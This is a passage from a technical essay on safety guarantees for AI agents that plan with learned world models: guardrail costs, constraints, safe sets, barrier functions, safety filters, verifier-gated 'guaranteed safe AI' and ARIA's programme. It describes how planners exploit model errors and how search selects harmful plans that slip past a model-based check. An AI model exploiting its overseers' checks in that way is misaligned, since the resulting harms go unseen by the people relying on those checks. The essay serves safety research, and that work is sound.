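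Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multipliers while the agent acts. They prove that the agent's long-run averages then meet the requirements with probability one. This works well for monitoring, where extra time in a region later makes up for too little time earlier, but it is much less useful for avoiding collisions.

These results suggest that if part of a guardrail has to be immutable, it should be the limit rather than LeCun's guardrail terms. A new task's objective can outweigh a fixed term, but adjusting a multiplier can keep the same limit in force.

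### When no plan meets the constraint

A hard constraint needs no weight. The planner rejects every plan in which the speed exceeds 6 and chooses the plan with the lowest task cost from the rest. It chooses a speed of 6 whether the task weight is 1 or 1,000, so premise 2 is true by definition for a planner that searches thoroughly.

A constraint causes difficulty when no plan can satisfy it. Suppose the vehicle is going downhill at 9 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by at most 1 metre per second in each step. Its next speed will be at least 8, so every plan breaks the constraint and the planner returns nothing. The planner's fallback rule then determines what the vehicle does. If that rule is to repeat the last command, the vehicle continues at 9, whereas a linear penalty of 10 would have made it brake to 8.

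*Implementation of soft-constrained MPC for Tracking using its semi-banded problem structure* (2024) notes that a controller with a feasible plan now may have none at the next step, because its model was inaccurate or something disturbed the system. In control engineering, the usual remedy is to soften some of the constraints. Limits on the controller's own commands can normally stay hard. In a lecture on MPC, Jones and Zeilinger use the example of an aircraft whose elevator can move 15 degrees either way and whose pitch is also limited. A controller can always keep its elevator commands within range, but a gust could push the pitch past its limit whatever the controller commands.

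Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023) let the user choose which constraints the controller may relax, and apply an exact penalty to those. If the penalty weight is large enough for the task, the controller satisfies those constraints whenever it can and still produces a usable plan when it cannot.

*Lexicographic priority* removes that dependence. The planner first finds the lowest guardrail cost that any plan can achieve, then compares task costs only among the plans that achieve it. The vehicle would brake to 8 on the hill and settle at 6 afterwards, whatever its task weight. Some proposals for making agents accept shutdown use the same ordering. However, even the smallest difference in guardrail cost overrides any difference in task cost. If a learned guardrail gives 0.001 to one harmless plan and 0.002 to another, the planner has to take the first, even if only the second reaches the goal.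 Designers can reduce this problem by treating all plans with a guardrail cost below a small threshold as equally safe.

### SafeDreamer's cost limit in a learned world model

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, built a planner with a rule of this kind and tested it in simulation. They name LeCun's 2022 design as a precedent. Their world model predicts each latent state and its reward and cost. The guardrail is learned rather than hard-wired. During training, the simulator reports a cost whenever the agent touches an obstacle or enters a hazardous area, so the agent has to break some rules to learn the guardrail.

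At each decision, the planner runs six rounds of the cross-entropy method, which V-JEPA 2-AC also uses. Each round samples 500 action sequences of 15 steps. If enough of the sequences have a predicted cost below the limit, the planner ranks those by reward and discards the rest. If too few do, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first, so the search keeps moving towards safer plans even when none of the sampled ones meets the limit.

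For tasks with camera input, Huang and colleagues set the limit at a total cost of 2 per episode of 1,000 steps. They avoided a limit of zero because the learned cost model can assign small positive costs to completely safe states, so the planner might have rejected every plan. In another version, they added a Lagrangian multiplier, partly to deal with hazards more than 15 steps away.

Another version trains a policy on imagined sequences, also under a cost limit, and then acts without planning. In five tasks with camera input, it earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent with a world model, and its cost was 94.3% lower. Huang and colleagues repeated each experiment five times. They also tested the trained policy in three driving simulators.

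| Simulator and what counts as a cost | Agent | Task result | Mean cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing: wheels skidding | DreamerV3 | Reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| | SafeDreamer | Reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne: touching barriers or fences | DreamerV3 | Reward 32.2 | 56.36 |
| | SafeDreamer | Reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| MetaDrive: collisions or leaving the road | PPO with reward shaping | Arrived in 72% of runs | 14.1 |
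| | SafeDreamer | Arrived in 100% of runs | 2.2 |

SafeDreamer is based on DreamerV3, a world-model agent that ignores the cost, so the first two comparisons show the effect of taking cost into account. In Car-Racing, nearly all the skidding disappeared and reward fell by under 2%, while in FormulaOne reward fell by 21%. The MetaDrive comparison comes closer to comparing a penalty with a constraint, since reward shaping folds the cost into the reward. But PPO, which learns by trial and error, has no world model, so the difference may have another cause. The MetaDrive result also comes from only ten test runs on the road used for training.

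These results are good evidence that a learned cost with a limit can make an agent much safer at a task it has practised, but they do not guarantee safety. The average cost in MetaDrive corresponds to about two steps per episode in a collision or off the road. Huang and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task, so they did not test whether a guardrail learned in one task works in another. They also found that the world model's accuracy greatly affected how far the cost fell.

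### When the search misses a safe plan

A planner can have the right weight, an accurate model and a safe plan available, and still choose an unsafe one, because it considers only a sample of the possible plans. If a fraction $p$ of the plans it samples from is safe, the probability that $N$ independent samples include no safe plan is

$$(1-p)^N.$$

When one plan in a thousand is safe, a batch of 500 samples contains no safe plan 61% of the time. Later rounds of sampling improve the odds if the least bad plans resemble the safe ones, but they can also concentrate the search in the wrong place. Increasing the guardrail's weight does not help if every plan in the batch violates it.

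The benchmark results include a milder case of this problem. In one task, the agent can push a box quickly by wedging its head into a gap in the box. The trained policy discovered this, but the planning versions had difficulty finding it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the planners tried too few sequences, and that these were too short. Here the planners missed only a better way to do the task, but a planner can miss a safe plan for the same reasons.

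A sampling planner can also produce an unsafe plan by averaging safe ones. If half of its best plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average goes straight into the obstacle. Repeated rounds of sampling usually settle on one side, but not always. SafeDreamer's planner draws its final action sequence from the distribution fitted to the best plans, so the action it carries out may not belong to any plan it has scored.

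Planners that use gradient descent can also settle on an unsafe route when a safe one exists. If a person stands in the middle of a corridor, the coffee robot may start with a route that passes too close on the left. Shifting that route further left can run it into a wall, while shifting it toward the safe route on the right first raises the cost, because the robot would pass even closer to the person. The search then stops at the best unsafe route on the left.

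The planner can detect all of these failures after the search by predicting the result of its final plan once more and comparing each guardrail cost with its limit. This check can stop the agent from carrying out a plan that the world model predicts to be unsafe, but it cannot find a safe plan.

### Policies that act without the guardrail check

Premise 1 fails when an agent stops planning, as in the faster mode of LeCun's architecture. SafeDreamer's trained policy also acts without a guardrail check, although it did not learn by copying a planner.

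For example, the vehicle's planner chooses exactly 6 in every state it meets during training, and a network learns to imitate it with an average error of 0.1. The network will sometimes choose 6.1, and on an unfamiliar road it may choose 8. No cost term can correct these choices, because nothing computes the cost when the network acts. Ramirez and colleagues point out that, in constrained training generally, a model can meet its constraint on the training data and break it on new data.

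Skipping the planner did not make SafeDreamer less safe on average. Its lowest published costs in the driving simulators came from the trained policy, as did the 94.3% reduction. The planner earned more reward in a task with moving obstacles, perhaps because it could predict their movements in real time. A trained policy can therefore be a sensible choice, but the evidence for its safety is a measured failure rate. The policy is not "safe by construction" in LeCun's sense, because the agent no longer uses the guardrail when it acts.

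The usual reason for skipping the planner is to save time, and checking the policy's output can preserve most of that saving. SafeDreamer's planner makes about 45,000 one-step predictions per decision, because it simulates 500 sequences of 15 steps in each of six rounds. Predicting where the policy alone would lead over the same 15 steps takes only 15 predictions. If the predicted path breaks a guardrail, the agent can reject the policy's action and search for another. If the search finds no acceptable action, the agent needs one that is safe to take without a new plan.

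## Staying safe beyond the planning horizon

When an agent's search fails, it needs a safe action to fall back on, and it has one only if its earlier choices left one available. Premise 3 assumes they did. Guardrail costs alone do not ensure this, as the loaded cart example showed. Control engineers have several methods that ensure it, but each needs information that the designers of a general-purpose agent may not have.

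### A car that brakes too late

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at its current speed. Its planner looks one second ahead. The guardrail cost is very high for any predicted state in which the car touches the obstacle, and zero otherwise.

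In one second the car covers 20 metres, so the plan to keep driving has no guardrail cost until the obstacle is 20 metres away. From there, even full braking leaves an impact speed of

$$\sqrt{20^2 - 2\cdot 5\cdot 20} \approx 14 \text{ metres per second}.$$

The world model was accurate, but the collision became unavoidable just inside 40 metres, one second before the plan to keep driving had any guardrail cost. Neither a heavier guardrail nor a hard constraint would have helped, because every plan the car followed up to that point satisfied both.

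Looking slightly more than four seconds ahead would solve the problem at this speed, because the car needs four seconds to stop. At 40 metres per second it would need eight. Designers must therefore know how long the slowest escape from danger takes, and some escapes take much longer than braking. A drone over open water has to turn back while its battery still holds enough charge for the flight home, perhaps twenty minutes before anything goes wrong. Longer plans are also harder to search, and prediction errors have more time to grow.

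### Safe sets and terminal constraints

A *safe set* is a set of states, all acceptable, from each of which some action keeps the system inside the set. If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle in metres, the car's safe set is

$$S = \{(d, v) : d \ge v^2/10\}.$$

A car in the safe set stays there if it brakes fully, because its distance to the obstacle and its stopping distance then shrink at the same rate. A car 30 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second is in an acceptable state, because it has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set, because no action can prevent the crash.

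A *terminal constraint* fixes the planner by requiring every plan to end in the safe set, and the horizon can stay at one second. When the car is 60 metres from the obstacle, holding its speed for a second takes it to 40 metres, on the edge of the safe set, so that plan is still admissible. When the car is closer than 60 metres, every admissible plan includes some braking. The car brakes fully from 40 metres at the latest and stops as it reaches the obstacle, so in practice designers would add a margin.

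The repaired planner has *recursive feasibility*: if a safe plan exists now, one will also exist at the next planning step. Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), in *Constrained model predictive control*, gave the standard account of the conditions for this, and the proof is short. Suppose the planner has found actions $a_0, \dots, a_{N-1}$ whose predicted states $s_1, \dots, s_N$ all meet the guardrails, with $s_N$ in $S$. Let $\kappa$ be a rule that gives, for each state in $S$, an acceptable action that keeps the system in $S$. For the car, the rule is to brake fully. The agent carries out $a_0$ and, if the model is right, arrives in $s_1$. It can now form the plan

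$$a_1, \; a_2, \; \dots, \; a_{N-1}, \; \kappa(s_N).$$

This plan passes through $s_2, \dots, s_N$, which the planner has already checked, and its last action leads to another state in $S$, so it meets every constraint. The same argument applies at every later step, so an agent that starts with a safe plan always has one.

The agent can also store the rest of its old plan and use it whenever the search for a new one fails, so it still has a safe plan if a sampling planner misses the only one. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) applies this to cars. If the vehicle cannot compute a new fail-safe manoeuvre, the previous one remains valid.

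*Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) calls such sets "extremely challenging (if not impossible) to compute" when the dynamics or constraints are nonlinear. Designers can avoid the computation by requiring every plan to end at rest, but this can rule out most of what the system could safely do. With a one-second horizon, the car could never exceed 5 metres per second, the highest speed from which it can stop within that second. A longer horizon raises this limit.

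The planning diagrams in LeCun's Harvard lecture contain no terminal safe set. The critic in his 2022 architecture could play a similar role by learning from past crashes to assign a high cost to states outside the safe set. But the proof requires a set that the system can stay in, and a learned estimate may include states from which the system cannot stay safe. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) makes this point about learned terminal sets in general, and adds that designers can soften the terminal constraint, like others, when no plan meets it.

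### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the long plan with a test of the next state. It is a function $h$ that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it, and for every state $s$ in the set some action must satisfy

$$h(s_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

If the agent always takes such an action, then after $t$ steps $h(s_t) \ge (1-\gamma)^t\, h(s_0)$. If the agent starts inside the set, the right side is never negative, so the agent never leaves.

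The parameter $\gamma$ sets how quickly the agent may use up its margin. For the car, $h = d - v^2/10$ is the number of metres to spare after an emergency stop. If the car chooses an action every tenth of a second, holding its speed of 20 m/s uses up 2 metres of margin per step. With $\gamma = 0.1$ it may lose at most a tenth of its margin in a step, so it has to start braking gently once the margin falls below 20 metres, 60 metres from the obstacle. With $\gamma = 1$ it can hold its speed until it is about 40 metres from the obstacle and then has to brake hard. *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020) adds the condition to a planner as a constraint, so that the agent starts to avoid an obstacle before the obstacle comes within its planning horizon.

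An ordinary guardrail cost is not a barrier function. The distance $d$ alone is positive until the moment of impact, but if a car is one metre from the obstacle and approaching at 20 metres per second, no action can keep $d$ positive. A barrier function for the car therefore needs the speed term, which designers can only work out if they know how well the car brakes.

*Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* (2023) proves that the condition can also bring a system back to the safe set after it has left, provided that some action satisfies the condition at each step. The car has no such action at 30 metres, where its margin is −10 metres. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the condition requires a margin of at least −9 metres at the next step, but full braking leaves it at −10 metres.

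### Computing the safe set by reachability analysis

Nobody had to search for the car's safe set, because a formula from school physics gives it. *Reachability analysis* computes the set for systems with no such formula, by working backwards from harm. Let $\ell(s)$ be the margin between state $s$ and the nearest harmful state, negative if $s$ is itself harmful. Let $w$ stand for a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. Starting from $V_0 = \ell$, the computation repeats

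$$V_{k+1}(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a \min_w V_k\big(f(s,a,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V_k(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have over the next $k$ steps if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The first round identifies the states from which harm is unavoidable within one step, the second identifies those from which it is unavoidable within two, and so on. Once further rounds leave $V_k$ unchanged, the states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest safe set, and $V$ can serve as a barrier function with $\gamma = 1$.

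The standard computation stores $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 values for each number in the state, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points, and a drone described by three positions and three velocities needs a trillion. A grid is impractical for V-JEPA 2-AC's latent state, which has about 360,000 numbers. Designers of such systems would have to compress the state or learn an approximate $V$, and they would lose the guarantee unless they could bound the error. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) offers a compromise for smaller systems, using reachability analysis to correct a barrier function designed by hand or learned from data.

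### Filters that override only unsafe actions

The methods so far limit what the planner may choose. A *safety filter* instead checks each proposed action before it reaches the motors, whatever produced the proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, designed a *predictive safety filter*, which needs only a small terminal safe set and extends it by planning. Given a proposed action $a_{\text{prop}}$, it solves

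$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert a_0 - a_{\text{prop}} \rVert \quad \text{subject to the limits at every step and } s_N \in S.$$

If some backup plan begins with the proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged. Otherwise it sends the closest action that does begin a backup plan. If it finds no solution, it follows the most recent backup plan it found, and when that plan ends it switches to a controller that keeps the system in the terminal set.

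Suppose the car is 41 metres from the obstacle and its planner proposes holding its speed for another tenth of a second. The car would then be 39 metres away, but it needs 40 metres to stop. The filter instead brakes at about 2.5 metres per second squared, the mildest braking that keeps an emergency stop possible. At 45 metres, the filter would have accepted the planner's proposal.

This design avoids two weaknesses of guardrail costs. A fixed guardrail weight can fail when people assign a more demanding task, but a new task changes only the proposed actions, so the filter's limits stay the same. The filter also doesn't need premise 1 to hold, because it can check actions from a policy that acts without planning. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the filter could even supervise a learner driver.

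They guarantee that the system meets its limits at all times with a probability set by the designers. Since a learned model is never exact, they compute a "tube" around each planned trajectory that contains the real one with that probability, and they tighten the limits on the plan so that the whole tube stays within the original limits. The tube widens with each step and where the model is less certain, so the system can enter unfamiliar states only cautiously. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a recovery mode with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the filter works, though the system may exceed its limits on the way.

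### What designers have to know

| Method | Dynamics | Disturbances | Safe set | Control authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal constraint | Accurate over the whole horizon | A bound for each step | A terminal set and a controller that stays in it | Enough to hold the terminal set |
| Barrier function | Accurate one step ahead | A bound for one step | All of it, expressed as $h$ | A suitable action in every state with $h \ge 0$ |
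| Reachability analysis | Accurate over the whole region analysed | The worst case | Computed from a definition of harm | The limits on every action |
| Predictive safety filter | Accurate along the backup plans | A bound or a probability distribution | A small terminal set | Enough to reach the terminal set and hold it |

On a wet road, the car's brakes might manage only 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The car would need 50 metres to stop, and if it still began braking 40 metres from the obstacle, it would hit it at about 9 metres per second. Designers can prevent this by computing the safe set from the worst braking they expect, but a bound that covers ice can make the car almost useless. If braking could fall to 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 200 clear metres ahead at its current speed.

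The car's control authority can also be too limited to avoid a collision. If a lorry is coming the other way on a single-lane road, stopping doesn't help, and the car may have no safe set.

Engineers can supply these four items for a vehicle or a chemical reactor, whose equations and limits they know, but designers of a general-purpose agent would have to supply them for every environment it might enter. Researchers have begun to learn safety filters directly in a world model's latent space, though the guarantees depend on the model's accuracy.

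### Guardrails at every level of a hierarchy

For long-term goals, LeCun proposes planning on several levels, each with its own guardrail costs. In his example of a trip from New York University to Paris, the upper level predicts the state "at the airport", which becomes the goal of a lower level. That level then plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. He claims on the same slide that "Guardrail objectives ensure safety at every level".

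But an agent can satisfy its guardrails at every level and still get into danger. Suppose a car's upper level plans in one-minute steps and aims to be past a railway crossing in a minute. It predicts only the states before and after the crossing, neither of which is dangerous. The lower level plans five seconds ahead, with guardrails against collisions. A queue has formed beyond the crossing, so the lower level avoids a collision by stopping behind the last vehicle, which leaves the car on the tracks. Another car pulls up behind. By the time a train comes within the five-second horizon, the car cannot get off the tracks.

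The abstract plan was safe only if the lower level could carry it out safely. To ensure that it can, designers need a property linking the two levels. Let $E$ turn a detailed state into an abstract one, and suppose the upper level predicts that an action leads from $z$ to $z'$. Then from every detailed state $s$ with $E(s) = z$, there must be a sequence of detailed actions that avoids harm at each step and ends in a state $s'$ with $E(s') = z'$, from which the agent can continue safely. The guardrail costs do not enforce this property by themselves.

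One way to establish a link is to make the upper level's model a *sound abstraction*, one that allows for every outcome the detailed system could produce. A sound model would include "stuck on the crossing" as a possible result of driving on, and the upper guardrail would reject the plan until there was room on the other side. Learned models can lose such details, as the higher levels of H-JEPA did with the distractor's position.

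If the abstraction is only approximately right, designers can sometimes pay for the error with a margin. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves a result of this kind for barrier functions computed on a latent state. Suppose the latent model's one-step error is at most $\delta$, and $h$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of error. The barrier condition then weakens to

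$$h(s_{\text{next}}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s) - L\delta,$$

which keeps $h$ only above $-L\delta/\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the error can change the car's margin by 1 metre per step, the car may end up 10 metres outside its nominal safe set, so the designers have to draw the boundary 10 metres earlier. They also need a $\delta$ that holds throughout the region where the car operates. A low average error on test data does not provide one. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for agents that learn a symbolic abstraction along with their predictive model, so that software can check plans against it, and cites earlier work on world models with measurable abstraction error.

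A better defence of LeCun's claim than the one on his slide is that every movement passes through the lowest level. If that level has a real safe set, it can block any goal that would take the agent outside the set, and a bad abstract plan only wastes time. This works for a robot arm that must not hit anyone, but not for harms that the lowest level's state leaves out, such as being hit by a train that is still two minutes away. The upper levels need guardrails because of these slower harms.

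### Extending the guarantee to advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems the kind of assurance that control engineers give aircraft. A system qualifies if it combines a world model, a specification and a *verifier*, which either proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model or bounds the probability that it fails to. The AI can remain a black box because it can act only through outputs that have passed the verifier.

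LeCun's design also has a world model, and its guardrail costs serve as a specification, but it has no verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues also ask more of the world model, which must cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too many. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide, from Level 0 (no world model) to Level 5 (specifications that hold in every possible world). A JEPA fits their description of Level 1, a trained black-box simulator. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model.

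The verifier can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for $n$ steps will meet it in the real world with probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a thousand steps, this gives only 37%. Reaching 99% requires an error probability of about one in 100,000 per step.

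Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the system to watch for signs that its world model is wrong and hand over to a trusted backup system if it finds any. They point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state first. The developer could also apply a terminal constraint to the whole deployment by approving the AI for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

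### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show accurate world models are possible. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

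The second reply seems the least convincing. A model can predict one course of events well enough to plan harm without covering every outcome that matters for a safety guarantee. Every safety measure rests on assumptions, but some need far fewer than others. For example, a robot arm too weak to injure anyone is safe around people even if it can't predict what they will do.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and interpretable, and suggest listing each person's possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check them all. The system's usefulness then depends on how many behaviours are listed. If every pedestrian on the pavement might step into the road at any moment, a car can guarantee safety only at walking pace. If the designers exclude sudden steps, the proof covers only pedestrians who don't make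 them.

Formal proof also takes a lot of work, even for simple software. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do most of that work, since checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one and can be done with a few hundred lines of trusted code. They concede that harm is hard to define formally, but answer that most other approaches need such a definition too. They recommend starting with narrow systems, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

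### The state of the programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. Its original goal was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

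The programme has since moved away from that goal. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI for the purpose, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon. His successor, Nora Ammann, published a revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely", and that £18 million meant for the cancelled strand will go towards open-source tools that AI agents can use to build models and proofs.

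ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page reports that the agency also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although the first-round projects will finish. ARIA had wanted to demonstrate a safer alternative to offering powerful AI through a general-purpose chat interface, but it says the pace of progress has since disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA now prioritises cybersecurity in its applications funding, and eight projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

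These changes mean that the programme's first large demonstrations will concern software, where the world model is much easier to get right because the meaning of a program is already exact. This is consistent with the 2024 paper, which recommended narrow early applications. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on a real helicopter. Proofs about software still depend on the hardware, however, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

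Ammann plans to extend the work to energy networks, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, but lists the pace as an open question. The programme is due to end in late 2027. No source code describes those physical systems, so people have to write a model by hand or train one on data.

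## Errors in the learned world model and how planning finds them

Premise 4 requires the world model's predictions to be right for the plan the agent carries out. Guardrail costs, hard constraints and safe sets are all applied to predicted states, so one wrong prediction can let a harmful plan pass all of them. No learned model is right everywhere, so whether the premise holds well enough depends on how quickly small errors add up and how often the search for a good plan picks one whose outcome the model predicts wrongly.

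### How errors add up over a plan

The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event $A$:

$$d(P,Q) = \max_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A)\rvert.$$

Suppose the coffee robot's world model assigns zero probability to a person stepping in front of the robot in the next half-second, while the real probability is 0.001. The distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state is then at least 0.001.

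Now suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action along a plan. It is a standard fact that two such distributions can share their random draws so that the results differ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If the predicted and the real trajectory start from the same state and share their draws, they stay together for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, the same expression as in the bound of Dalrymple and colleagues. They therefore separate with probability at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$, which is never more than $H\varepsilon$. The real trajectory can break a guardrail that the predicted one respects only after they separate. Therefore

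$$\Pr(\text{real violation}) \le \Pr(\text{predicted violation}) + H\varepsilon.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, a plan with no predicted violation can still violate a guardrail with probability up to 0.1. The bound is nearly exact in the worst case. If a person steps into the robot's path with probability 0.001 at every step and this is missing from the model, the real probability of a violation over 100 steps is 0.095.

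Replanning keeps errors from compounding, but it does not remove this sum, because the first predicted step can be wrong for every new action. A robot that acts every half-second for eight hours takes 57,600 steps. Keeping the total probability below 1% would require $\varepsilon$ to be below about one in six million.

Total variation is too strict a measure for models that predict a single next state. If the predicted position is always a millimetre off, its distance from the real one is 1, the maximum, even though the prediction may be accurate enough. Designers can instead count a prediction as correct if it falls within a tolerance, and add a margin to each guardrail as they would for an approximate barrier function.

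### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually measure a model's error as an average over data that resemble its training data, but the bound applies only if $\varepsilon$ limits the error on the chosen plan. An average error of 0.001 can mean that the model predicts 999 of every 1,000 transitions perfectly and gets the other one completely wrong.

If a plan meets each kind of situation at most $c$ times as often as the data did, the model's average error on the plan can be up to $c$ times its average error on the data. Suppose one step in 1,000 of the coffee robot's recordings was on a wet floor, and the chosen route is wet all the way, so $c$ is 1,000. A model with an average error of 0.001 on the recordings could then be wrong at every step of the route. If the recordings contain no wet floor, the average error on them gives no information about the model's error on the route.

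### How searching selects for errors

A planner also makes it more likely that the chosen plan contains an error. Suppose a check based on the world model misses 1% of harmful plans, independently of one another. Among 1,000 candidate plans, 100 are harmful, and these score best on the task because they take a shortcut past people. A plan picked at random is harmful and passes the check with probability

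$$0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001.$$

The planner instead discards the plans that fail the check and takes the best of the rest. It therefore chooses a harmful plan whenever at least one passes, which happens with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

The two cases use the same model and the same check, and differ only in the search. A more thorough search makes it more likely that a harmful plan will pass the check. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner scores 8,000 candidates per action, and if a tenth of them were harmful and tempting in this way, at least one would pass more than 99.9% of the time. To bring that probability back to 0.1% with 100 harmful plans, the check could miss only one harmful plan in 100,000.

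Real errors are not independent, because similar plans lead to similar predictions. If the check missed either all 100 harmful plans or none, the probability of missing at least one would be only 1%, so the 63% figure is only illustrative. But errors shared by many neighbouring plans are easier for a planner to find. The cross-entropy method and gradient descent both move towards plans with a low predicted cost, which can lead them into a region where the model underestimates the danger.

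Graded costs have the same problem. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a real cost of 5, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will pick the plan whose cost is most underestimated, at about 1.8, even though it is no better than the others.

### Model exploitation

In reinforcement learning with a learned model, *model exploitation* means that an agent improves its predicted results by taking advantage of the model's errors, while its real results stay the same or get worse. The risk is greatest when the agent learns only from recorded data, because it never finds out that a prediction was wrong. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in this setting a model should not "hallucinate profitable transitions in unknown regions".

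*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows such a transition. A simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training recordings never showed it entering one of the two. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped out of it to a safe place. A planner using this model could treat the forbidden region as a shortcut.

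In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found that a planner called TD-MPC2 seemed to exploit errors in its learned model. They trained it on recordings of an expert doing Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. TD-MPC2 succeeded in 12% of trials, while three other world models trained on the same recordings succeeded in 78% to 94%. Its trajectories soon left the region the recordings covered, "fooling the predictor". The same code did well on nine other control tasks when it could gather new data during training, which let it visit the states where its model was wrong and learn the real outcome. A guardrail can rarely rely on this correction, because the agent would have to cause the harm to learn about it.

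### Penalising uncertain predictions

One remedy is to make plans more expensive where the model is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (2020), short for model-based offline policy optimisation, subtracts a penalty for estimated model error from every predicted reward. For a planner that minimises costs, the equivalent is to add the penalty. Let $C(a)$ be the real expected cost of plan $a$, $\hat C(a)$ the predicted cost and $U(a)$ the estimated model error along the plan. Assume that for every plan

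$$\lvert C(a) - \hat C(a)\rvert \le \lambda U(a).$$

The planner picks the plan $\hat a$ with the lowest $\hat C + \lambda U$. For any other plan $a$,

$$C(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat C(\hat a) + \lambda U(\hat a) \;\le\; \hat C(a) + \lambda U(a) \;\le\; C(a) + 2\lambda U(a).$$

The first and last steps use the assumption, and the middle one holds because the planner preferred $\hat a$. If some route has a real cost of 1.5 and a penalty $\lambda U$ of 0.1, the chosen plan has a real cost of at most 1.7. This bound holds for any number of candidates because the assumption covers every plan at once. MOPO's main theorem is a similar result for policies, showing that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

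The result limits only the total cost, so good task performance can still offset a broken guardrail. Designers can avoid this by correcting the guardrail cost separately. If $\lambda U$ bounds the error in the predicted guardrail cost $\hat G$, and the planner accepts only plans with $\hat G(a) + \lambda U(a) \le b$, then the real expected guardrail cost is at most $b$.

The penalty depends on $U$, which designers cannot check directly. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that calculating the model's true error would require the real transition probabilities, which are unknown. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO's practical version uses a heuristic instead. The heuristic is based on an *ensemble*, a group of models trained separately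 on the same data. The models tend to agree where data was plentiful and differ where it was scarce. If they all make the same mistake, $U$ is close to zero, and no reasonable $\lambda$ makes the penalty large enough to offset the error.

The penalty can also make an agent too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when its data include expert behaviour. The method is still practical. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an uncertainty penalty to train controllers for real robots from recorded data.

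### Safety filters learned in a latent space

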